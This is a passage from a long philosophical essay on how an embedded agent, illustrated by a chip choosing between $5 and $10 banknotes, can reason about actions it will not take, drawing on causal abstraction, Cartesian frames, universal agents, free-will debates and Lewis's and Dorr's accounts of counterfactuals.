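The condition also depends on which interventions are allowed. In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) imagine an election with 99 voters in three groups of 33, where members of the same group respond to advertisements in the same way. A model that records only each group's total works well if the only interventions are to run the advertisements or not. If someone can also make the third voter vote yes, the effect on the group's total is unclear because the total also depends on the other 32 voters. Similarly,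 raising the voltage of one transistor in the chip may not correspond to any definite choice. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) describes such changes as partial interventions on the higher-level variable.

Beckers and Halpern think that exact transformations are too easy to find. Two models that differ in important ways can satisfy the condition if the probabilities are chosen conveniently, and a convenient ω can hide differences between their interventions. They therefore derive ω, the second translation, from the first. Their *strong abstraction* also requires the simple model to be right about every intervention on its own variables. Their most demanding version, *constructive abstraction*, adds the requirement that each variable in the simple model correspond to a separate group of variables in the detailed one. They expect this version to be the most useful in practice.

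To check whether do(A = 5) is safe for a given purpose, the engineer can list the effects she cares about, put the circuit in each state that counts as picking $5, and see whether those effects are the same every time. If they differ, she can add variables to the program-level model until they are the same, but with enough variables the model becomes the circuit diagram.

### Looking for programs inside neural networks

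Researchers now run a version of this check on neural networks, where they can read and change every number inside the system. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose causal abstraction as an account of what it is for a physical system to run a program. They require a mapping from the system's states to the program's states that preserves the effects of interventions. Earlier accounts required only a mapping between states, and critics objected that such mappings are so easy to construct that almost anything would count as running almost any program.

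Their example is a small program that reads four binary digits. One step, B1, gives 1 if the first two digits match and 0 if they don't. Another, B2, does the same for the last two. The output is 1 if B1 and B2 are equal. They show that this program is a constructive abstraction of a neural network with thirteen variables, none of which looks like B1.

In the network, two hidden units together represent B1. The first unit holds the first digit minus the second, and the other holds the second minus the first, with negative values replaced by zero. Both units are 0 if the digits match, and the pair is either (1, 0) or (0, 1) if they don't. So "B1 is 0" has two realizers, just as "picks $5" does on the chip.

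We can test the mapping with an *interchange intervention*, which sets part of the network to the value it would have had on a different input. When we run the network on the digits 0, 0, 1, 0, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the output is 0. We then replace the values of the two hidden units with those they take when the first two digits are 1, 0. In the program, this changes B1 to 0, which matches B2, so the output should become 1. The network also outputs 1, as it would if we had used the digits 0, 1 instead.

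In large networks, the match is seldom perfect. According to Asiaee's *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), researchers grade how well the program describes a network by how accurately it predicts the results of interchange interventions. A method published in 2023 extended this kind of test to large language models. A 2025 paper by Geiger, Icard and colleagues proposes causal abstraction as a foundation for *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to find out what algorithms a trained network runs. A researcher might claim, for example, that one component of a language model copies earlier words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that such a claim is causally correct if intervening on "copying" in the description has the same effects as intervening on the component.

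The method is harder to use on an agent's own untaken actions. An interchange intervention copies values from another run of the same system. If an agent takes the $10 on every input, there is no run in which it takes the $5, so there are no values to copy. An engineer could still force the circuit into a state it never reaches by itself, but Geiger and colleagues note that constructive abstraction covers only values that occur on some input.

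They also show that a system's behaviour when nobody interferes doesn't settle which of its features to treat as variables that can be changed one at a time. In a rival model of their small program, D1 records whether the first two digits match, and D2 is computed directly from all four digits and records whether the two comparisons agree. The output copies D2. The two models always give the same output, and each can be translated into the other without loss. Yet changing B1 in the original program changes the output, while changing D1 in the rival model doesn't, even though both variables record whether the first two digits match.

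### A closed model has no outside

Pearl remarks in *Causality* that if we include the entire universe in a model, causality disappears because interventions disappear. Nothing then distinguishes the person intervening from the thing she intervenes on.

The engineer can set the chip's choice because she is not part of her model of the chip. If we add her to the model, the choice depends on whether she reaches in, which depends on her brain. We can still ask what would happen if she reached in, but to answer with an intervention we have to set her decision from outside the larger model. If we keep enlarging the model until it includes everything, nobody is outside it to intervene.

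An embedded agent is in this position from the start. Nobody will reach into the chip, yet when it calculates do(A = 5), it describes a chip that picks $5 even though its circuits lead to p1. This fiction is harmless if nothing else depends on what led to the choice. Here the payout depends only on the choice, so the chip gets the right answer. If another machine had already read the chip's source code and acted on what it found, the fiction might matter a good deal.

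One response is to define causation without interventions. In *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models*, Miao (2023) proposes that causes are the inputs of mathematical functions and effects are the outputs. No one has to intervene from outside the model, because a function has a value for each input whether or not that input ever occurs. Part of Miao's explanation for the direction of causation is that many functions can't be run backwards. For example, if y = x², we can't work out x from y alone. But the chip's equation can be run backwards, since we can infer from a payout of $5 that the choice was $5. Somebody still has to specify that the choice causes the payout, and that both choices are possible inputs.

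### Who draws the line around the agent

Scott Garrabrant's *Cartesian frames*, which he introduced in 2020, make the boundary explicit. A frame consists of a set of options for the agent, a set of possible states for its environment, and a rule that says which world results from each combination. We can write a small one as a table, with the agent's options as rows and the environment's states as columns:

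| | Cash machine is full | Cash machine is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Chip picks $10 | Chip gets $10 | Chip gets nothing |
| Chip picks $5 | Chip gets $5 | Chip gets nothing |

The entry in the same column but the other row shows what would happen if the chip did something else. That entry exists even if the chip is certain which row it is in, so a frame passes the first test easily. A frame also gives exact meanings to "control" and "observe". The agent can *control* whether something happens if one of its options guarantees that it happens and another guarantees that it doesn't. It can *observe* whether something is the case if, for any two of its options, it also has the option of doing the first if the thing is the case and the second if it isn't.

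Garrabrant proves that an agent can't both observe and control the same fact, as long as the environment has at least one possible state. If it could, it could choose to prevent the fact if it obtained and bring it about if it didn't, and no world fits that description. So in a frame where the chip controls its choice, it can't also observe that choice before making it. This conflicts with the story of a chip that reads its own source code, learns that it will pick $10, and then decides what to do.

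But a frame doesn't tell us how to find the rows. The same set of worlds has many frames. In one, the agent is the program, and in another it is the program together with the engineer. A third has only one row, "the circuit goes into p1", so the chip has no alternatives. Garrabrant intended this flexibility so that he could compare different ways of dividing one world into agent and environment. But a designer who wants to know what the chip could have done is partly looking for the list of options, which a frame takes as given.

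In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Zachary Kenton and colleagues try to identify agents by experiment. They define agents, roughly, as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. A mouse that runs right because there is cheese there would learn to run left if running left led to the cheese instead. A stone that rolls right would keep rolling right whatever lay at the bottom of the slope. To apply the definition, they add *mechanism variables* to a causal model. These represent the rules by which the ordinary variables get their values. An experimenter changes the rule that connects actions to outcomes and checks whether the rule that produces the action changes in response. If it does, the action variable is a decision.

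The engineer could test the chip by making the $5 button pay $20 and letting the chip learn about the change. If it switched to the $5 button, she would have evidence that its choice is a decision and that it is trying to get money. If it kept picking the $10 button, she would have reason to treat it as a simple mechanism, at least where money is concerned. This test is better than relying on her intuitions about what looks like an agent, but she still chooses the candidate variables and changes the rules from outside.

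Neither method passes the third test as it stands, because a designer still has to specify the agent's boundary. The chip might apply Kenton and colleagues' experiment to a description of itself, by working out what its program would do if the payout were different. But it would then have to reason about its own behaviour in circumstances that will never arise, which is a version of the original problem.

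### Universal agents that predict their own actions

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, in effect treats its actions as interventions. Its hypotheses about the world take actions as inputs and give probabilities only for what it will observe. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study an agent without this special treatment, which they call *joint AIXI*. It uses a single probability distribution for the whole sequence of actions and observations, so it models its own actions by the same rules as everything else. It scores an action by conditioning on it.

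They prove that this agent can fail to learn a very simple environment, in which each observation copies the action before it. This is the chip's equation, G := C, repeated forever. For some infinite sequences of actions, joint AIXI never settles on a confident prediction that the next observation will match the action, although a person would see the pattern at once. The probability that joint AIXI gives to the whole run of correct observations falls towards zero, while the probability that AIXI gives stays above a fixed positive number.

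The trouble comes from the actions. Like AIXI, joint AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so it may have no hypothesis that describes its own behaviour. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions. They point out that joint AIXI might never produce such a sequence itself, so they don't know whether it would behave badly in practice. Joint AIXI's distribution also reserves some probability for the sequence stopping. They prove that if this probability is shared out among the possible continuations, the agent eventually learns any deterministic environment, including the one that copies its actions. Whether this extends to environments with randomness is an open problem.

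A more ambitious remedy is to enlarge the set of hypotheses until it includes the agent. A *reflective oracle*, which Fallenstein and two colleagues described in 2015, is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same device. An agent with such an oracle can consider worlds that contain agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter think this resolves the failures they found, but they see a serious drawback in that the agent still has unlimited computing power.

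*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, builds on this work. Their agents have beliefs about *universes*, each of which describes the agent and its surroundings together. To choose an action, an agent has to derive a function from actions to observations from these beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues consider using do(a), under which an agent would learn about its universe from its observations but not from its own actions. They choose ordinary conditioning instead, because it lets similar agents cooperate and because current AI models learn conditional probabilities and don't easily allow for causal interventions.

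This choice brings back the division by zero. They avoid it by requiring a *grain of uncertainty*, meaning the agent gives every possible history some probability. Including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough. The agent then acts as if its action decided which universe it lived in, because each action rules out the universes where it does something else. No outside intervention is needed, so Pearl's difficulty doesn't arise.

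But a little uncertainty guarantees only that there is an answer, which may not be sensible. Suppose an agent considers two universes. In the first, it takes the $5 and gets $5. In the second, it takes either banknote at random and gets $0, $1, $5 or $10 with equal probability. Taking the $10 would rule out the first universe, so the $10 scores (0 + 1 + 5 + 10) / 4, or $4. The $5 scores between $4 and $5. The agent takes the $5, and every time it gets $5 the first universe seems more likely. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents' predictions become accurate if the true universe is among their hypotheses, but this applies to what the agents actually do and see. Considering more universes helps only if the agent gives enough weight to those in which it takes the $10 and gets $10.

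These universal agents are also given part of the boundary between themselves and the world. In both papers, actions and observations alternate in a history, so the agent never has to find out which events in the world are its actions. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring removed this assumption in 2012. In their most extreme model, the agent is just a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes its environment. Wyeth and Hutter agree that this model seems to capture all the problems of being embedded, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

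## What it means that an agent could have done otherwise

Before we can intervene on an action, or make it a row in a Cartesian frame, we have to count it among the things the agent could do. If the chip was always going to be in p1, it isn't obvious that the agent could pick $5. Philosophers usually discuss what an agent could do as part of the topic of free will, because many of them think that a person acts freely only if she could have done something else.

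### The consequence argument

Peter van Inwagen's *An Essay on Free Will* (1983) contains the *consequence argument*, the best-known argument that determinism leaves everyone with a single option. *A master argument for incompatibilism?* puts it informally: if determinism is true, whatever happens is a consequence of past events and laws that we can't control, and we can't control the consequences of things we can't control, so we don't control our own actions.

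Cyr and Gilley (2025), in *No Easy Compatibilism*, set out the formal version. Let Np mean "p is true, and nobody has or ever had any choice about whether p". There are two rules:

- *Rule Alpha.* If p is logically necessary, then Np.
- *Rule Beta.* If Np and N(if p then q), then Nq.

Let P be a description of the whole world at some time before there were people, L a statement of the laws of nature, and Q the proposition that a certain woman waves to a friend.

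1. Necessarily, if P and L are true, Q is true. This follows from determinism.
2. So, necessarily, if P, then (if L then Q).
3. By Alpha, N(if P, then (if L then Q)).
4. NP, because the past is fixed.
5. By Beta, N(if L then Q).
6. NL, because the laws are fixed.
7. By Beta, NQ.

According to this argument, nobody ever had a choice about the wave. If the argument is sound, it applies to every human action, and it is hard to see why it would not also apply to what a computer chip does.

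Thomas McKay and David Johnson's counterexample to rule Beta involves a coin that nobody tosses, though someone could have. Nobody has a choice about whether the coin fails to land heads, since nobody can make a fair coin land heads, and the same is true of tails. Alpha and Beta then imply that nobody has a choice about whether it fails to land at all. But someone does, because she could have tossed it. Van Inwagen revised the argument in response. *A timid response to the consequence argument* (2023) still finds the inference poorly motivated, because the examples that might support it without begging the question fail to do so.

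Traditional compatibilists reject step 4 or step 6 instead. Some say that if the woman had not waved, the past would have been different. Others, such as David Lewis, say that the laws would have been different. Both groups deny that we must hold both the past and the laws fixed when we ask what she could have done, but neither thinks that anyone can change the past or break a law. They still have to explain what "could" means.

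### Trying, dispositions and wiggle room

G. E. Moore suggested in 1912 that "she could have done otherwise" means, roughly, that she would have done otherwise if she had chosen to. This is the *conditional analysis*. The conditional can be true even if determinism ensures that she never makes the other choice.

In *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, List (2011) objects that the conditional analysis makes ability too easy to have. Imagine someone so afraid of spiders that she can't even try to pick one up. If she tried, she would succeed, since spiders are light. The conditional analysis therefore implies that she can pick one up, but most of us would say that she can't. List also adapts a logical test from Keith Lehrer. Suppose that she does not try, and that if she does not try, she can't do it. These two statements imply that she can't do it, but they don't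 imply that she would fail if she tried. So "she can" and "she would if she tried" don't mean the same thing. In *Agentive modals and agentive modality*, Kearl and Wallace (2024) conclude from past failures that probably no conditional analysis will succeed.

The designer objects to the conditional analysis for a different reason. It explains ability with a statement about what would happen if the agent made a choice that it will not make. She wanted a definition of such statements, so relying on the analysis would be circular.

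Michael Fara and Kadri Vihvelin appeal to *dispositions* instead. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and on this view an agent can do otherwise if she is disposed to do so when she tries in suitable circumstances. Unexercised dispositions are consistent with determinism. But List describes a pianist who is disposed to play a Beethoven sonata flawlessly, yet freezes at an audition. She keeps the general disposition but can do little to play better then and there. Similarly, if the chip is disposed to pick whichever banknote is worth more, it keeps a disposition to pick the $5 in suitable circumstances, even while it is on its way to p1. That disposition doesn't determine what would follow from picking the $5 today, when the circumstances are not suitable.

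Christopher Taylor and Daniel Dennett would consider worlds that differ slightly from ours. A "narrow" method admits only worlds exactly like ours up to the moment of choice, and in a deterministic universe the chip picks $10 in all of them. A "broad" method also admits worlds with slightly different pasts. On this method, the chip could have picked $5 if a tiny change in an earlier voltage would have led to p3.

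List thinks this might seem somewhat ad hoc. It also has the odd consequence that a well-made chip, whose choices don't depend on small fluctuations, would have fewer options than a badly made one.

### Responsibility without alternatives

Some compatibilists give up the claim that free agents could have done otherwise. In Harry Frankfurt's 1969 example, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action and will force him to do it if he shows any sign of deciding against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never interferes. Jones could not have done otherwise, but he seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black. We could add a similar guard that would force the chip's circuit into p1 if it were about to enter p3. If the guard is never triggered, the chip picks the $10 in the same way as before.

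John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), gave an account of responsibility that fits such cases. They ask whether the mechanism that actually produced the action *responds to reasons*. To find out, we hold the mechanism fixed, change the reasons, and see whether the action would sometimes change too. Black is not part of the mechanism that operated, so we leave him out. If Jones would have refused on learning that the action would kill someone, this counts in favour of his being responsible.

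The engineer's test of making the $5 button pay $20 works in much the same way, by varying the program's input and letting the program produce the output. The designer needs to keep today's payouts and vary the output instead. A complete table of what the chip would pick at every set of payouts has no entry for picking the $5 button when it pays only $5. The table would show that the chip chooses well, but the chip can't use it to work out what would happen if it made the worse choice.

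### Histories that branch at only one level

List keeps the requirement that the agent could have done otherwise, and interprets it as a real possibility, not a conditional or a disposition. The main claim of his paper, circulated in 2011 and published in 2014, is that an agent can have several possible futures even if physics allows only one.

The model starts with a set of physical states. A *history*, h, assigns a state to every time, and Ω is the set of all histories that the laws allow. We write h_t for the part of h up to time t. Determinism then says that histories never branch:

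for any h and h′ in Ω and any time t, if h_t = h′_t, then h = h′.

One history is *accessible* from another at a time t if the two are the same up to t. Something is possible at t if it happens in at least one accessible history, and necessary if it happens in all of them. Under determinism, the only history accessible from a given history is that history itself, so only what actually happens is physically possible.

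List then adds a second level. An *agential state* is the state of an agent and its large-scale surroundings, as our best theory of agency describes them. A function σ takes each physical state to the agential state it realizes. Because of multiple realizability, σ can take many physical states to the same agential state. Applying σ at every moment turns each physical history into an agential history. Accessibility is defined as before, except that only the agential histories have to match up to t. Something is *agentially possible* if it happens in at least one of these accessible histories.

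For the chip, let r1 to r4 be the states of the circuit just before p1 to p4. Suppose that all four realize the same agential state, in which the chip is comparing the banknotes. Time runs upwards:

```
        Physical histories             Agential histories

t = 2   p1    p2    p3    p4        picks $10     picks $5
        |     |     |     |                \       /
        |     |     |     |                 \     /
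t = 1   r1    r2    r3    r4               comparing
```

None of the physical histories branches, since r1 leads only to p1, r2 only to p2, and so on. But the agential history can continue in two ways. The actual chip is in r1, so picking $5 at t = 1 is physically impossible. But it is agentially possible, because r3 realizes the same agential state and leads to a choice of $5.

The branching depends on σ. If r1 and r2 realized "wants more money" while r3 and r4 realized "wants less money", the agential histories would not branch either. So the model proves that physical determinism is consistent with agential alternatives, but not that any particular agent has them.

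To show that people could have done otherwise, List appeals to the sciences of human behaviour. Economists and psychologists explain behaviour by supposing that people choose among several options. He argues that we should take this at face value, as we take physicists' talk of electrons. He thinks ordinary language also supports his view. The linguist Angelika Kratzer argued that "can" always means "can in view of" something, which speakers often leave unstated. A traveller can fly from London to Paris in view of the available transport, but perhaps not in view of her bank balance. List thinks that when we say Brutus could have chosen not to murder Caesar, we mean in view of Brutus's capacities as an agent, not the full physical history of the world.

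List argues that an agent's action need not be a fluke just because her state is consistent with several actions, since an action can be possible without being rational. Decision theorists first identify the available actions and then the best one, and they don't treat the choice as random.

Critics have mostly not disputed the formal result. Wright (2022), in *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, accepts it but argues that theories of choice are designed to explain behaviour, so the alternatives they assume may not be the kind that blame requires. Galeazzi and Rendsvig, in *On the Foundations of the Problem of Free Will*, likewise find the model consistent but philosophically inadequate.

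### A consequence argument across levels

In *What's wrong with the consequence argument* (2019), List accuses van Inwagen of a category mistake. The argument starts from physical facts about the past and ends with a claim about what an agent can do, and List thinks this confuses two levels of description. Cyr and Gilley reply that we can sensibly ask whether someone had a choice about an electron being in a particle collider, since she may have pressed the button that put it there.

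Birch (2020), in *Free Will and the Cross-Level Consequence Argument*, shows how to connect the physical and agential levels explicitly. He objects that List's definition of agential accessibility assumes that only the agential past limits what an agent can do, which an incompatibilist denies. Birch therefore leaves agential accessibility between agential histories undefined and adds two principles about it. In his framework, a "world" is a physical history paired with an agential history.

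- One world is agentially accessible from another at t only if its agential history is agentially accessible and its physical history is physically accessible.
- A proposition of any kind is agentially possible if it is true in some agentially accessible world.

Let N*p mean that it is not agentially possible for p to be false. Rule Beta is valid for N*, because if p and "if p then q" are true in every accessible world, so is q. The coin is no longer a problem for the rule. If someone could have tossed it, it lands heads in some accessible world, so N* does not apply to "the coin does not land heads".

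Let P₀ be the initial physical state of the universe, L the physical laws, Ψ the claim that agential histories depend on physical ones according to σ, and Q the claim that the agent does what it actually does. With one rearrangement left out, Birch's argument is:

1. Necessarily, if P₀, L and Ψ are all true, Q is true. (Determinism and supervenience)
2. So N*(if P₀, then if L, then if Ψ, then Q).
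3. N*P₀. (Fixed Past)
4. So N*(if L, then if Ψ, then Q).
5. N*L. (Fixed Laws)
6. So N*(if Ψ, then Q).
7. N*Ψ. (Fixed Mapping)
8. So N*Q.

The new premise, Fixed Mapping, is hard to reject. The chip has no option that would turn p1 into a way of picking $5, and people can't choose which thoughts their brain states realize.

Birch's argument depends mainly on the first of his two principles, which implies that every agentially accessible world has the same physical past as ours. Fixed Past follows immediately. Birch acknowledges that a compatibilist could reject the principle, but he expects many to accept it because they think that nothing physically impossible is agentially possible. List does not accept it, and in a 2019 passage that Birch quotes, he objects to any such redefinition, arguing that the agential "can" is "a higher-level notion". Birch answers that we often apply "can" to physical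 events, for example when we say that we can't stop a virus mutating. He also doubts that ordinary language should decide how we build a formal framework.

In the chip example, the two philosophers disagree about whether to hold r1 fixed. The agential history in which the chip picks $5 passes through r3 or r4, but the circuit was actually in r1. That history is therefore available if we hold only the agential past fixed, but not if we hold the physical past fixed. Cyr and Gilley conclude that List has implicitly given up the fixity of the past or of the laws, and that he must give the same defence as any traditional compatibilist. Sekatskaya (2024), in *Supervenient fixity and agential possibilities*, notes that compatibilists can reject fixity in reply to any version of the consequence argument. This doesn't undermine List's conclusion, but it makes the appeal to levels look less like a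 new reply and more like a proposal about which facts to hold fixed.

### Whether the branching is only ignorance

*Free will as a higher-level phenomenon?* (Gebharter, 2020) puts the objection in terms of probability. In its example, the world begins in one of three physical states, with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The second and third realize the same agential state but eventually lead to different actions. Given that agential state, the action that follows from the second physical state has probability 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5) = 0.375 and the other has probability 0.625, so the agential history seems to branch.

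But the world begins in just one of the three states. If we give that state a probability of 1, as Gebharter thinks we must, one action has a probability of 1 and the other 0. The intermediate probabilities could describe an agent who doesn't know which state she is in. That would explain why she feels free, but List wanted to show that she is free.

Gebharter says that determinism requires the extreme probabilities because it requires the world to be in a particular physical state. But an indeterministic world is also in one particular state at each moment. Determinism adds that this state has only one possible continuation. The alternatives disappear because Gebharter conditions on the exact physical state. List and Birch disagreed about whether we should do that when we ask what an agent can do.

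In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List answers objections of this kind. He takes indeterminism at the agential level to mean that the agential state leaves several continuations open. Someone who objects that the physical state leaves only one open is repeating that physics is deterministic, which List has already granted. He also doubts that there is always a fundamental level. He and Marcus Pivato showed that an endless series of levels could be deterministic at the even-numbered levels and indeterministic at the odd-numbered ones, and nobody could say whether such a world is "really" deterministic.

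These replies show that agential possibility is well defined and need not refer to anyone's ignorance, but not that an agent should keep relying on it after learning more. Cyr and Gilley imagine a video game in which two different strings of code can realize the same scene. The game seems able to continue from that scene in two ways, but each string leads to only one of them. They say that a player who found out which string was running would be right to conclude that she had no real alternative. Human players seldom read the code as they play, and people can't read their own brain states, but the chip may well be able to read its own program.

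### A program that knows its own code

List says his view would be refuted if psychology became deterministic. An agent's psychological state would then leave only one action open, so the agent could not do otherwise in List's sense. He thinks this is unlikely for people, because genes, upbringing and other known influences explain only part of the variation in people's behavior.

The source code of a deterministic program is a deterministic theory of it, and a higher-level one, because it describes the program rather than the voltages. Suppose an agential state of the chip specifies its code, inputs and memory contents. Barring hardware faults, each such state has exactly one continuation. In the diagram, r3 and r4 could then not realize the same agential state as r1 and r2, because they would have to involve a different input, different memory or a fault. The branching would disappear,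 and by List's standard the chip could not have picked $5.

To get the branching back, we have to describe the chip more coarsely, perhaps as something that wants money and has two buttons. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, which he revised in 2025, favours descriptions of this sort. He says that a system has free will if it meets three conditions:

- It is an *intentional agent*, which pursues goals on the basis of something like beliefs and desires.
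- It has *alternative possibilities*.
- It has *causal control*, which means that its beliefs, desires and intentions are the difference-makers for its actions.

List considers the objection that AI systems run deterministic algorithms and so never have more than one course of action open to them. He replies with the two-level model. At the micro-level, an AI system performs vast numbers of binary operations in logic gates, and what is possible depends on its exact micro-state. At the macro-level, it carries out cognitive tasks, and what is possible depends only on a coarser macro-state. If the best explanation of the system treats it as an agent that chooses between alternatives, then determinism at the micro-level is irrelevant. The system can also be predictable and still make choices, just as List chooses a non-alcoholic drink even though his friends can predict that he will.

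List doesn't think that every optimizing program has free will. We can describe a chess computer as considering all the legal moves and choosing the best one, but we can also describe it as a rule that takes each position on the board to the next. The second description explains its behaviour equally well and is arguably simpler, so List thinks that attributing free will to the machine would over-interpret it. He says the same about a thermostat. A more complex system could have free will if explaining its behaviour without mentioning its goals became practically infeasible.

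The chip is simpler than a chess computer, so by this standard it has no free will. But it still has to compare banknotes, just as a chess computer has to compare moves. An agent can need action counterfactuals whether or not it has alternatives in List's sense.

List's test concerns which explanation is best, but for a more complex system, the best explanation for an engineer may not be the best one for the system itself. A large program might be too complicated for people to predict from its code, yet able to prove what it will do in a particular case. People would have good reason to describe it as choosing, while the program would have a complete explanation of its next action that didn't mention choice. List does not discuss a program in this position.

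The coarse description may be right even for such a program, but agential states include beliefs, including the program's beliefs about itself. Suppose the chip correctly believes that it runs a certain program on certain inputs, and this program picks $10. There may be other physical histories in which the chip has the same belief and picks $5, but in all of them the belief is false or the hardware fails. The $5 is therefore still agentially possible, but only because something might have gone wrong. This resembles the case of the agent that would take the $10 only after radiation damage and therefore valued it at −$40.

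### A list of options without their outcomes

Suppose List's account counts both banknotes as options for the chip. The designer also needs an outcome for each option. The model defines "possible" and "necessary" but contains no rule for "would". (List published a separate paper, *Special-Science Counterfactuals*, in 2022.) Picking $5 is possible if it happens in at least one accessible history, but the model doesn't determine which accessible history would have been actual if the chip had picked $5.

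The difference matters when outcomes vary, for example if p4 overheats the neighbouring circuit and p3 doesn't. Picking $5 then leaves the chip better off in some agentially accessible histories and worse off in others, and nothing in the model favours one result over the other.

We could try adding the rule that "if the chip picked $5, it would get x" is true when the chip gets x in every agentially accessible history in which it picks $5. In the original example, this correctly gives $5 for picking the $5 and $10 for picking the $10. With the overheating circuit, the rule doesn't determine the chip's total. For an agent that takes the $10 only in histories with radiation damage, it implies that taking the $10 would yield −$40. And if the agential description is detailed enough to rule out picking the $5, there are no histories to check, so "it would get nothing" and "it would get a million"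 are both vacuously true. The arrow that agent A wrongly relied on had the same defect.

David Storrs-Fox suggested another addition, that an agent is able to do X only if X is agentially possible and the agent would succeed if it tried. List mentions this but sets it aside for simplicity. The second condition rules out flukes. A beginner at darts might hit the bullseye, but it is not true that she would if she tried. This condition is Moore's conditional again, and it can't be evaluated in the model.

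Predictors raise a different problem. An agential state includes the agent's large-scale surroundings, so in Newcomb's problem it includes whether the opaque box is full. Suppose the predictor is never wrong in any history that the laws allow. Then the agent takes only the opaque box in every history where it is full, and both boxes in every history where it is empty. Once the predictor has acted, she has only one agentially possible choice, so she has no other option to compare it with. If the predictor sometimes errs, both choices are possible again, but when the opaque box is full, she takes both boxes only in histories where the predictor made a mistake.

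All the histories in Ω obey the laws. So if physics is deterministic in both directions, every history in which the chip picks $5 also differs from the actual history at all earlier times. There are very many such histories, and they differ from the actual one in many ways besides the choice. To say what the chip would have got, the designer has to select some of them or allow a history in which the circuit is in r1 and a law fails.

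## Holding the past and the laws fixed while varying the choice

To imagine the chip picking $5 today, the designer has to suppose a different past or different laws, because r1 and the laws together imply that it picks $10. But nothing the chip does now can alter either, so she seems to have good reason to hold both fixed.

Schwarz (2014), in *Decision-making under determinism*, traces the problem to the fact that an agent controls neither the distant past nor the laws, yet the two together imply her choice, which she is supposed to control. She therefore can't hold fixed everything outside her control and still vary her choice. Van Inwagen, in his consequence argument, treats this as a reason to deny that she has a choice. A decision theorist who wants to keep comparing options has to let something outside the agent's control vary too.

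Gallow (2021), in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, sets out the alternatives with four claims about someone who chose option a in a deterministic world:

1. If she had not chosen a, no law of nature would have failed.
2. If she had not chosen a, the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same.
3. If she had not chosen a, at least one actual truth would have been false.
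4. If B would have been true and C would have been true, then anything that B and C together guarantee would have been true as well.

Claims 1, 2 and 4 imply that every actual truth would still have been true, including that she chose a, which contradicts claim 3. Claim 3 is hard to give up, because without it nothing depends on anyone's choice and every option gets the same score. Most philosophers who discuss the puzzle reject claim 1 or claim 2.

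### A small miracle before the choice

David Lewis rejects claim 1. On his account, counterfactuals depend on what happens in the nearest worlds, and therefore on how he measures nearness. Ahmed, in *Causal Decision Theory is false*, illustrates this with Richard Nixon and a button on his washing machine. Nixon doesn't press the button, and we ask whether his clothes would have been ready an hour later if he had. The nearest worlds where he presses it match ours exactly until shortly before the press. Then a small miracle happens. Perhaps a neuron fires in his brain that did not fire in our world. This violates our laws, but everything afterwards obeys them, so the button goes down, the machine runs, and the clothes are ready.

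Lewis had a good reason to keep the past almost intact. McNamara (2024), in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, uses Frank Jackson's example of Fred, who teeters on the edge of a high roof and then steps down. One onlooker says that Fred would have died if he had jumped. Another replies that Fred isn't suicidal and would have jumped only if there had been a net below, so he would have lived. Both seem right, because they hold different facts fixed. The second onlooker is *backtracking*, reasoning from the imagined jump to what must have come before it. Someone deciding whether to jump needs the first onlooker's answer, since jumping wouldn't cause a net to be there.

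On Lewis's account, if a woman who kept her hand still had raised it, a law would have been broken. This seems to give her an alarming power. In 1981 Lewis replied by distinguishing two abilities. She is able to do something such that, if she did it, a law would have been broken, but she is not able to break a law, because her act would have to violate a law itself or cause something that did. Moving her hand faster than light would be such an act. If she raised it in the ordinary way, the miracle would have happened a moment earlier, in a neuron, and her act would not have caused it. The distinction requires the miracle to come before the act, and some critics doubt that Lewis's account of nearness guarantees this.

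### The same visible past with different particles

Cian Dorr rejects claim 2 instead. On his account, the nearest worlds where the woman raises her hand obey our laws perfectly. They also resemble ours in *macro-history*, the history of things large enough to see, but their particles are arranged slightly differently. If the laws fix the past as well as the future, these differences go back to the beginning of the universe, although they may be very small throughout.

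David Albert and Barry Loewer reach a similar view from statistical mechanics, the part of physics that explains heat and gases by probabilities over arrangements of particles. Roughly, they hold fixed the laws, the present large-scale state of the world apart from the decision, and the assumption that the universe began in a highly ordered state. They then work out what is probable given the decision by averaging over all the arrangements of particles consistent with the decision and everything they hold fixed.

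Dorr objects to miracles because, on Lewis's account, someone who is confident that a deterministic physics is true must also believe that it would have been false if she had scratched her nose this morning. Gallow agrees that this is hard to accept, since a different choice would not have overturned our best physical theories. But Dorr's alternative implies that if someone had dropped a cup, the early stages of the big bang would have been different. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, observe that this also sounds wrong.

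In the chip example, Lewis's account keeps the circuit in r1 and lets a transistor violate the laws. Dorr's account starts the circuit in a different state, such as r3, which leads to p3 under the laws. List counted histories of this kind as agentially possible, but Dorr adds a rule for choosing among them.

### Betting on the laws and on the past

Arif Ahmed found bets where these differences affect what an agent should do, so they matter for more than what we say about neurons and the big bang.

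In the first bet, as Williamson and Sandgren present it, a scientist must either endorse or deny a deterministic system of laws, L. She is nearly certain that L is true, and she cares only about being right, which is worth 1, while being wrong is worth 0. She obviously ought to endorse L. But causal decision theory asks what she would get from each option, and on Lewis's account the answers are:

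| What is actually the case | If she endorsed L | If she denied L |
|---|---|---|
| L is true and she endorses it | 1 | 1 |
| L is true and she denies it | 0 | 0 |
| L is false | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, she is right to endorse L, but if she had denied it, a small miracle would have occurred, L would have been false, and she would still have been right. In the second row, she is wrong to deny L, but if she had endorsed it, a small miracle would have made L false and she would still have been wrong. The third row assumes that if L is false, it would have been false whatever she did.

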